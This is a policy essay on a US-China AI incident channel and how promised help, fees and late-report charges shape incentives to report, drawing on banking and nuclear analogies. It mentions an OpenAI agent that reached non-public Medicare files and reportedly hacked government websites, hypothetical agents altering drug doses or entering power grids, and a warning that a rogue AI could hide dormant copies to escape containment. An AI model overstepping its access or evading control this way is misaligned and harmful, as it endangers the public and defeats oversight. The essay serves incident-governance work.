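Critics have focused on what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash, and who will answer at each end. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and that nobody has specified what information each side would share. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement of what would happen after an alert.

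A definition would help an official on night duty decide whether an event is serious enough to tell a rival government. Without one, the official's safest course is probably to wait for a superior. In a September interview with The Straits Times, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommended named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He thought such a mechanism could work without deep trust, because it requires only that both sides recognise a shared vulnerability.

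Lee and Hedlin write that the channel faces an earlier obstacle because neither country's AI companies currently supply the information it would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress. In September, leading American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to find and fix safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is designing ways for companies to report incidents, but it cannot enforce them.

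The Chinese government has more power over its companies. Its internet regulator has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and agencies share responsibility for supervising AI, and Lee and Hedlin think some of them lack the skill to judge what a company tells them. The government could therefore order a company to report and still not understand the report in time to warn anyone.

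### Whether anyone has promised assistance

The two governments have agreed on a channel for telling each other that something has happened, but none of the statements about it includes a promise of assistance. Their officials may have discussed more in private.

Those involved in the AI channel have probably said nothing about help because nobody has negotiated terms of assistance. Their silence is not constructive ambiguity in the central bankers' sense. Corrigan could have said more about rescues, and he explained that he preferred not to because uncertainty would make banks more careful. Nobody involved in the AI channel has publicly given such a reason. The proposal was only days old when the presidents endorsed it, and officials left the details to later talks. The topics they have since proposed concern prevention, such as testing models before release. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*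 (2026), likewise suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Other omissions look deliberate. The negotiators chose to leave out export controls, presumably because including them could have ended the talks. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Diplomats sometimes also use the phrase "constructive ambiguity" for wording loose enough that both sides can accept it, and the unresolved choice between "SI" and "AI" may be an example. None of this is meant to make AI companies more careful by leaving them unsure whether they would get help.

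Earlier agreements on crisis communication also left out assistance. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* summarises a proposal by Christian Ruhl, modelled on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first, in 1963, created the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The second, in 1971, required each country to tell the other at once about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and to make its own weapon safe, but neither country promised to help the other do so.

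A company deciding today whether to report an incident cannot tell whether governments are deliberately silent about rescue or have not yet settled the question. Freixas argued that banks would work out a central bank's rescue policy even if the central bank kept it secret. But if governments have never considered the question, there is no policy to work out, and even a well-informed company can only guess. In that case, governments could also publish rescue terms without giving up any deterrent they had been relying on.

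### Duties to report

Some governments already require companies to report incidents to domestic authorities, but not to other countries. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets a deadline of two to fifteen days for the first report, depending on the harm. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within fifteen days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. These laws may not cover early warnings. In California, for example, a developer must report losing control of a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, though it must also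 report some cases in which a model deceives it. None of the three laws promises help to a company that reports.

Older treaties on nuclear accidents and disease promise a reporting state somewhat more. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a state to promptly notify others of an accident that may spread dangerous radiation across borders. The other lets any member ask the others for help, and they must quickly answer whether they can give it and on what terms. They may refuse or ask for reimbursement. The International Health Regulations go further. A state must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. If the state asks for help, the organisation must provide technical guidance and, where necessary, send experts. The regulations also limit the travel restrictions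 that other states may impose, but this protection is weak. When South Africa reported the Omicron COVID-19 variant in November 2021, many governments banned flights from southern Africa within days.

The firmest of these promises comes from an organisation with its own staff, while the least reliable protection depends on frightened governments showing restraint. A state considering whether to report an AI incident could, similarly, reasonably trust an offer of experts more than an assurance that nobody will retaliate.

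### Ten weeks to warn Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents hacked websites including an Australian government data portal.

Even if the agent reached the files as late as the last day of June, the government did not hear about it for another 72 days. For at least the first month of that delay, nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent had done, so no promise of help could have produced a report. Closer monitoring might have led to an earlier report, so an incident regime has to encourage companies to look for trouble as well as to admit it.

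The second delay lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August the company found out. The terms of help could have affected this delay, but the dates do not show whether the company was hesitating or still establishing what had happened, which an accurate report requires and which takes some time. Even 10 days is more than three times New York's 72-hour limit. However, California's rule on loss of control would not have required a report if nobody was hurt.

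With an earlier warning, the Australian government could have checked what else the agent had reached and closed the gap it had used. In this case the victim was the one that needed help, and the most useful help was information that only the company had.

### How far the banking analogy goes

Some of what economists have learned about bank rescues should apply to AI incidents, although parts of the comparison fit less well. Like a bank, an AI company decides separately how careful to be and when to ask for help, and it can lose customers by admitting a problem.

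A troubled bank applies for its own rescue, but in the regime that the United States and China have outlined, a company takes the risk and a government reports it. A warning can therefore fail to get from the company to its government, or from that government to others. If companies warn their governments in time in 70% of cases, and governments pass on 70% of those warnings in time, foreign governments get a timely warning in only about half of cases. Promises between states can directly improve only the second step. The Straits Times describes private-sector involvement as a key element missing from the proposal.

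Governments also have motives that banks do not. A government may hide an incident to protect an important company or a secret military project, but it may also want to prove that it did not order an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how either country could reassure the other if AI agents got into its sensitive infrastructure. A prompt report would be some evidence of good faith, while silence would look suspicious if the other side later traced the agents. A government can therefore benefit from reporting early even if no help follows, whereas a bank has no similar reason to reveal that it is short of cash.

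Second, an AI company has no collateral to offer. Good collateral protects a central bank from losses, so it doesn't have to judge a borrower's whole business. Specialists who spend two weeks on a company's logs cannot get that time back if the company turns out to have been reckless. A rescuer that wanted to exclude reckless AI companies would have to judge their conduct, probably before anyone understood the incident.

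However, this rescuer has less money at stake. Thirty specialists at $2,000 a day cost $840,000 for two weeks, about one per cent of the $85 million loan in the earlier banking example. The larger risk is that the help does harm, for instance if an emergency shutdown disconnects a hospital. The nuclear assistance convention addresses a similar risk by generally making the state that asked for help responsible for claims against those who gave it.

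Help alone is likely to attract fewer reports from AI companies than from banks. A bank's failure usually ruins its shareholders first, but an AI company may come through an incident almost unharmed while hospitals abroad suffer. In the earlier reporting example, a bank that stayed silent had a 40 per cent chance of losing $100 million, an average loss of $40 million. If an AI company had the same chance of losing only $20 million, its average loss would be $8 million. If admitting the incident would lose it $30 million in business, it would stay silent even if help were certain and free.

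For the same reason, a threat to refuse help is hard to believe. A government whose hospitals are under attack will want to shut down the servers responsible, no matter how late the warning came or how careless the company was. Time inconsistency is even more severe here than in banking, because a central bank that refuses to save a bank mainly harms other people, while this government would be refusing to protect its own hospitals. A promise to help is easy to believe, at least for measures that also protect the helper.

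Central banks can also create money in their own currency, but nobody can train experienced analysts quickly. In this respect an AI rescuer resembles the Bank of England in 1866, whose reserve could run out. Bagehot argued for a high interest rate to save the reserve for those who needed it, and his argument may therefore apply better to specialists than to a modern central bank's money. It does not apply to warnings, because sending one to ten thousand hospitals takes about as much effort as sending it to ten.

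The greatest difference from central banking is that the rescuer may be a rival. Commercial banks do not normally compete with their central bank, but the United States and China compete in AI, and help often requires access to information that a competitor could use. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their output. China rejected the accusation. An American developer would be unlikely to invite Chinese specialists to examine its model a few weeks later, even if the help were free, and a Chinese developer would have similar doubts about American specialists.

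A rival might also ignore a warning or suspect a trick. The Straits Times reports that after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Ruhl, in the proposal summarised by Homeland Security News Wire, notes that China also did not use crisis lines when one of its balloons crossed the United States in 2023.

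Some help requires much less trust. If the software in the example is running on servers in China, the American company can send Beijing the addresses of those servers and a description of the software. Chinese officials can then close the accounts and warn their own hospitals without seeing the company's model. Analysing the model's logs might still require specialists both governments would accept. NASA filled a similar role for American pilots because it could not punish them. Neither government's statement about the AI channel names such a body.

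## Vague, fixed and graded terms compared for AI incidents

Governments that want early reports of AI incidents could keep the terms on which they offer help vague, fix them in advance, or fix some and leave others open. Most people who write about AI incidents want governments to fix at least some terms in advance, so the arguments for vagueness have to be taken from banking.

### The case for vague terms

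The argument for vague terms holds only if companies take less care when they expect help, vague terms lower the help they expect, and the extra care that results is worth more than the early reports that vagueness discourages.

Nobody has measured the first effect among AI companies. The evidence comes from banks, which reduced their borrowing after 2008 partly because rescue seemed less likely. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, extends the worry to AI by analogy. He uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting government aid. He thinks it can arise in AI if a disaster would be big enough to force an emergency response and if governments consider the industry too important to abandon. Aid can include containing an incident free of charge as well as a bailout, because the government still takes over a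 cost that the company would otherwise bear.

However, a disaster may turn the public and regulators against the whole industry, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did with American nuclear power. A company that expects a backlash has less reason to count on help, and Trout grants that backlash and bailout partly exclude each other. But a backlash also hurts careful competitors, so the careless company bears only a share of it. The first premise is plausible for AI, though untested.

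The second premise is much weaker and holds, at most, for money and relief from liability. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse relief to disaster victims or to let a critical industry fail. Nor could they credibly promise not to stop an attack on their own hospitals. Vagueness could still make a company less sure of money or relief from liability, because a government can withhold both and still stop the attack.

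The third premise depends on how much harm an early report prevents. In an earlier example, precautions lowered a company's yearly chance of an incident from 15 to 5 per cent, and an incident did $200 million of harm. Suppose that under vague terms every company takes precautions but none reports early. The average harm per company is then 5 per cent of $200 million, or $10 million a year. Suppose that under fixed terms no company takes precautions but all report early, and that an early report halves the harm. The average is then 15 per cent of $100 million, or $15 million a year, so vague terms do better. Fixed terms do better only if an early report prevents more than two-thirds of the harm.

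This comparison assumes that vague terms persuade every company to take precautions. If they persuade only half, the average harm under vague terms rises to $20 million, and fixed terms do better even when an early report only halves the harm.

Nobody has figures for real incidents. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that an AI system working against its developers could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once containment relaxes. Each day the incident goes unreported might then let the system hide copies in more places. But Gruetzemacher also allows that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, in which case even a prompt report might come too late.

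### The case for fixed terms

The argument for fixed terms depends on four premises: failing to report incidents harms others, parties report more when they are certain of help, the rescuer would keep its promise, and governments have some other way to ensure that parties take precautions.

The first has direct evidence from AI, since Australia could not check its systems while it waited to hear about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare files. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report, explains why companies may give such harm too little weight: the company that shares an incident faces the downsides, such as bad publicity, while the benefits are spread widely.

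A report only helps if somebody can act on it. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, warns that "reporting is not response" and that no American federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A government without responders cannot promise help, so it would have to hire them before publishing any terms.

The second premise rests on a loose analogy. The pilots and cartel members who came forward got protection from punishment, not technical help. In December 2025, 36 experts from governments, companies and universities discussed AI incidents at a closed meeting in London. According to The Future Society's summary, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), companies keep quiet because they fear reputational damage, legal liability and regulatory scrutiny. A promise of specialists removes none of these fears. It may attract small companies and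 governments with little expertise, but large developers probably care more about what prosecutors and customers will do.

An offer of help can discourage a company from reporting an incident if the help requires opening its records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, where concern about exposing commercial secrets led to under-reporting. An AI company with similar concerns may prefer a promise that nobody will inspect its model to a promise that thirty experts will help.

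A rescuer has good reason to keep a promise of help when helping also protects the rescuer. It may be less willing to keep a promise that requires sending its only specialists abroad during a second incident at home, or sharing technology with a rival. After the September summit with Xi, Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that even agreements with standing inspection bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, are hard to enforce when countries are in conflict.

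Narrow commitments are easier to keep than broad ones. Chatham House suggests that governments agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger specific procedures, such as reporting a threat when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon. They could do this without first negotiating a comprehensive treaty.

The best evidence for the last premise comes from nuclear power. The American Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and the industry collectively covers about another $13 billion, with the government as a backstop to both. But insurers already covered the operators' liability when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Afterwards, the operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants and a jointly owned insurer, whose premiums came to be influenced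 by the inspections. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, helped by a federal regulator that could revoke licences. The history supports inspection backed by insurance and law more than insurance alone.

### What others have proposed

Most proposals to protect early reporters combine a duty to report with some leniency. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would shield companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme, give governments the means to help companies make disclosures, and penalise negligent or deliberate misreporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators for companies that disclose near misses, and deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. *The California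 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) expects reporting to work better when companies share the regulator's interest in a risk, or when they get legal protection or another incentive.

These protections differ in strength. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the European Union's code of practice states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure a company's lawyers, but it does not stop victims from suing over the incident itself. European aviation law goes further. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, it combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the reporter and removes identifying details from reports.

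The experts in London saw drawbacks in every simple scheme. Harsh penalties discourage disclosure, purely mandatory schemes may attract empty reports, and purely voluntary ones may miss serious harm. One idea that gained support was requiring reports of severe incidents and inviting voluntary reports of near misses. Another was exempting companies from competition law when they share safety information, since they may otherwise fear an antitrust case.

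Fewer proposals deal with assistance. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate any containment. This is close to a promise of technical help, but a company might delay notifying the agency because it sees government coordination as a loss of control. For incidents that cross borders, the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) introduces a Future Society report that calls existing mechanisms inadequate and proposes six pillars for new ones.

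Proposals for state-backed insurance would set a price for help in advance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends layered insurance like that for nuclear power and argues that a government which commits early can ask for something in return, such as prompt incident reports. Trout's 2024 proposal would make large developers pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disaster. His later article prefers mandatory catastrophe cover, designed to bring the major developers into one specialised insurer, which they would ideally own.

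Charging a fee in advance avoids much of the conflict between care and reporting. In the example of safe and risky strategies, a company that is certain of free rescue gains $6 million on average by choosing the risky one. If that choice raises its fee by just over $6 million, the company has no reason to make it. The company has already paid by the time anything goes wrong, so the fee does not discourage it from asking for help.

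But the government must be able to tell risky companies from safe ones. Nuclear operators used to pay the government fees based on a reactor's maximum power, which gave them no reward for running it carefully. Trout would survey independent experts and developers about the chance of particular disasters, using a method called Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. Honest answers pay the most if respondents expect most others to be honest and have no other reason to lie. A developer might lie to lower its own fee, so the government could ignore its answers when setting that fee. The harder problem is that outside experts may know little about how a company supervises its agents. If fees also rose after every report, they would again discourage reporting.

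### Graded terms

Under graded terms, a rescuer sets different terms for different kinds of help. It promises technical help to anyone who reports early, but decides case by case whether to grant money or relief from liability. It tests parties against safety standards when there is no emergency, and charges those that hide an incident.

The technical support would include warning exposed networks, helping to shut down servers, and providing specialists when the reporter wants them. The rescuer would act without first examining the reporter's record, because the delay could harm people uninvolved in the incident.

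Money and liability relief encourage companies to be careless more than technical help does, so the rescuer decides on them after the emergency. It can still publish its guiding principles beforehand, as Tucker advises central banks to do. He also wants everyone to know in advance what happens when an institution reaches the limit of its powers. A rescuer could announce, without promising any amount, that a prompt report and complete logs will count in a company's favour. It can help victims without helping the company by paying hospitals at once and recovering the money later.

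Prequalification would reward care before an incident. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already outlines standards for governments. It grades disclosure rules in tiers from C, for basic requirements, practice or guidance, to S, for a full set of rules and supervision. For incident reporting, it checks whether a government has an official channel, requires reports, covers near misses and has published records of how it handled particular incidents. A rescuer could apply similar tests to companies, and charge those that pass less or consider their requests for money sooner.

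Technical help should not depend on whether a company qualifies, because that would exclude the companies that need help most, as the IMF's Contingent Credit Lines did. Publishing the list of qualified companies could also create a new source of stigma, since a company that lost its status would suffer if customers heard about it.

### The late-report charge

The two invented examples from banking show why the last element matters. To deter the risky strategy, the rescuer must charge the company more than $30 million, say $31 million. The charge could be a bill for the help, or compensation the company still owes to victims. It raises the cost of reporting from $35 million, of which $30 million is lost standing, to $66 million. Staying silent carries a 40 per cent chance of losing $100 million, which costs $40 million on average, so the company keeps quiet.

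Now suppose that a silent party whose incident escalates always pays a further D million dollars. Silence then costs, in millions:

0.4 × (100 + D) = 40 + 0.4D

Reporting is cheaper once D exceeds 65. A party that reports never pays D, so the rescuer can set D high without making honest reporting more expensive.

Investigators may be unable to prove that a company knew. If they can prove it in only half of the cases that escalate, D has to be twice as high. D also has to be higher for a company that would lose little from the incident itself, like the AI company in an earlier example that would lose only $20 million if its incident escalated.

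| Chance of proving concealment after escalation | D needed if escalation costs the party $100 million | D needed if it costs the party $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Over $65 million | Over $145 million |
| 50 per cent | Over $130 million | Over $290 million |
| 25 per cent | Over $260 million | Over $580 million |
| 10 per cent | Over $650 million | Over $1.45 billion |

A start-up with $50 million in the bank cannot pay any of these sums, so for small companies the rescuer would need other penalties, such as suspending a licence. Insurance would not solve this problem, because a company has no reason to fear a charge that its insurer pays.

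These figures may overstate the problem for some companies, because they include only the charge as an incentive to take care. If a company also counts the $35 million that a reported incident costs it even with free help, the risky strategy is worth 16 − 0.2 × 35, or $9 million. That is less than the safe strategy earns, so no charge is needed. A company will take care only if an incident costs it more than $30 million in total, and will report only if reporting costs it less than silence. The rescuer can satisfy both conditions when silence costs $40 million. For the AI company whose silence costs only $8 million on average, the rescuer also needs a late-report charge of more than $55 million, so such a charge matters most where the harm falls on outsiders.

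A company that reports late but voluntarily should be charged much less than one that is found out. Suppose D is $100 million, so silence costs $80 million, and a company misses the deadline by a day. If it must then pay the full $100 million for coming forward, reporting costs $166 million and it will never report. Reporting late stays cheaper than silence as long as the rescuer adds less than $14 million to the usual $66 million.

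Penalizing companies for hiding what they know may also encourage them to avoid finding out. An AI regime could borrow the American aviation waiver's test of what a pilot should have known and apply it to companies that keep no proper logs of what their agents do.

### Charging a powerful state

Governments could most easily impose the charge on their own companies. But Lee and Hedlin note that the United States has no specific federal reporting duty to enforce. A government might also be lenient with a company it regards as a national asset. Foreign governments have some power over companies that want to sell in their markets, and the European Union could penalise an American developer that hid an incident there.

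A charge on the state itself is much harder to impose. A fine of $65 million would cost each American about 20 cents, and nobody could force the United States or China to pay it. Trade penalties would hurt more, but they risk retaliation. In November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against new American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A penalty for a late report could easily start another trade dispute, in which the accused government denies having known anything.

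Governments could instead pay deposits into a fund in calm times and lose them if an agreed panel found that they had concealed an incident. This would avoid having to collect penalties afterwards, but a powerful state could refuse to join or to accept the panel. The other countries also could not credibly threaten to withhold technical help.

Suspicion already acts as a charge for not reporting. If one country finds another's AI agents in its power grid without having been warned, it may assume an attack. That could hurt the silent government far more than any fine, but it would also endanger both countries, and nobody can set the size of the harm in advance. Between the United States and China, a late-report charge is therefore most likely to work through domestic law, with each government penalising its own companies.

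### A near miss, an intrusion, a repeat offender and a false alarm

Suppose a small country's health ministry finds that an AI agent would have altered drug doses in patients' records if a clerk had not happened to stop it. The ministry does not know why the agent did this or whether other countries use the same software. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria that sort incidents into three groups: "escalate", for international coordination; "alert", for sharing information or supporting a country's capacity; and "discard". A near miss that reveals a flaw in systems elsewhere leads to an alert. In the paper's tests, the criteria flagged an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, although the exposure had done little harm, because it could have done a great deal.

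Vague terms give the ministry little reason to report, because reporting would reveal a weakness and might bring no help. Fixed terms suit the ministry well, since it lacks expertise and the promised help takes few resources to provide. Graded terms work equally well only if technical help does not depend on prequalification, which such a country would probably fail. The late-report charge has no effect, because a near miss by definition did not escalate. Credits for good faith would give the ministry more reason to report.

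If a company's AI agent enters a rival country's power grid, the company's home government mainly wants to avoid retaliation, while the rival needs information. Gomez and colleagues would escalate any loss of developer control without waiting for proof of harm. Vague terms are dangerous because each government must guess how the other will react. But a fixed promise never to retaliate after an early report would be hard to believe, and it would also protect a government that attacked on purpose and then reported an accident.

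Under graded terms, governments could make the narrower promise to treat an early report as evidence of an accident if it included the agent's access routes, the addresses of its servers and enough detail for the rival to remove the agent. Stopping the agent may require more trust than sending this information. Gruetzemacher expects containment across borders to need either coordination or a violation of another country's sovereignty. The two governments would have to agree beforehand which servers each may ask the other to disconnect, and how quickly.

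A company's third serious incident in two years raises the question of how far guaranteed help should go. Under vague terms, the rescuer can refuse to help, but the rescuer will not leave hospitals exposed to punish the company. Fixed terms that ignore the company's record give it no reason to improve. Under graded terms, the company still gets technical help, but it loses its prequalified status and any chance of receiving money, and it pays a higher charge.

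Raising that charge makes silence more attractive. If it rises from $31 million to $60 million, reporting costs the company $95 million, and the late-report charge has to exceed $137.5 million instead of $65 million. For every extra dollar charged to a repeat offender that reports, the late-report charge must rise by $2.50.

The rescuer also has to decide what counts as a repeat. A company that looks hard for trouble will report more incidents than one that does not, and it should not be penalized for this. Gomez and colleagues group incidents by root cause, which suggests a fairer test than counting reports. Three reports with different causes may be a sign of good monitoring, but if they share a cause, that suggests the company never fixed the fault.

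False alarms matter because companies often have to decide whether to report an incident before they know it is real. Suppose a company sees strange activity in its logs. If it reports, it loses $30 million in standing even if the alarm proves false, but it pays the other costs only if the incident is real.

| Terms | Company reports if the chance of a real incident is above |
|---|---|
| Vague: even chance of free help | Never reports |
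| Fixed: certain, free help | 86 per cent |
| Graded: certain help, $31 million charge, late-report charge of $70 million | 94 per cent |
| Fixed, with loss of standing cut to $5 million | 14 per cent |
| Graded, with loss of standing cut to $5 million | 16 per cent |

None of the three designs brings in doubtful reports unless it keeps the reporter's name confidential. Confidentiality matters far more than the choice between fixed and graded terms, though fixed terms do slightly better because they carry no charge for a real incident. But confidentiality also reduces the harm an incident does to a company, so under fixed terms companies may take less care. The rescuer would have to make up for this with fees or charges.

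False alarms cost little money. If thirty specialists at $2,000 a day need two days to dismiss one, it costs $120,000, so nine false alarms cost about $1.1 million. But they occupy the team for 18 days, during which a real incident may have to wait. A smaller group could sift reports first. Responders could also begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as the "circuit-breakers" that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidental losses of control. If they suspend a few rented servers for an hour and the alarm proves false, they can switch the servers back on.
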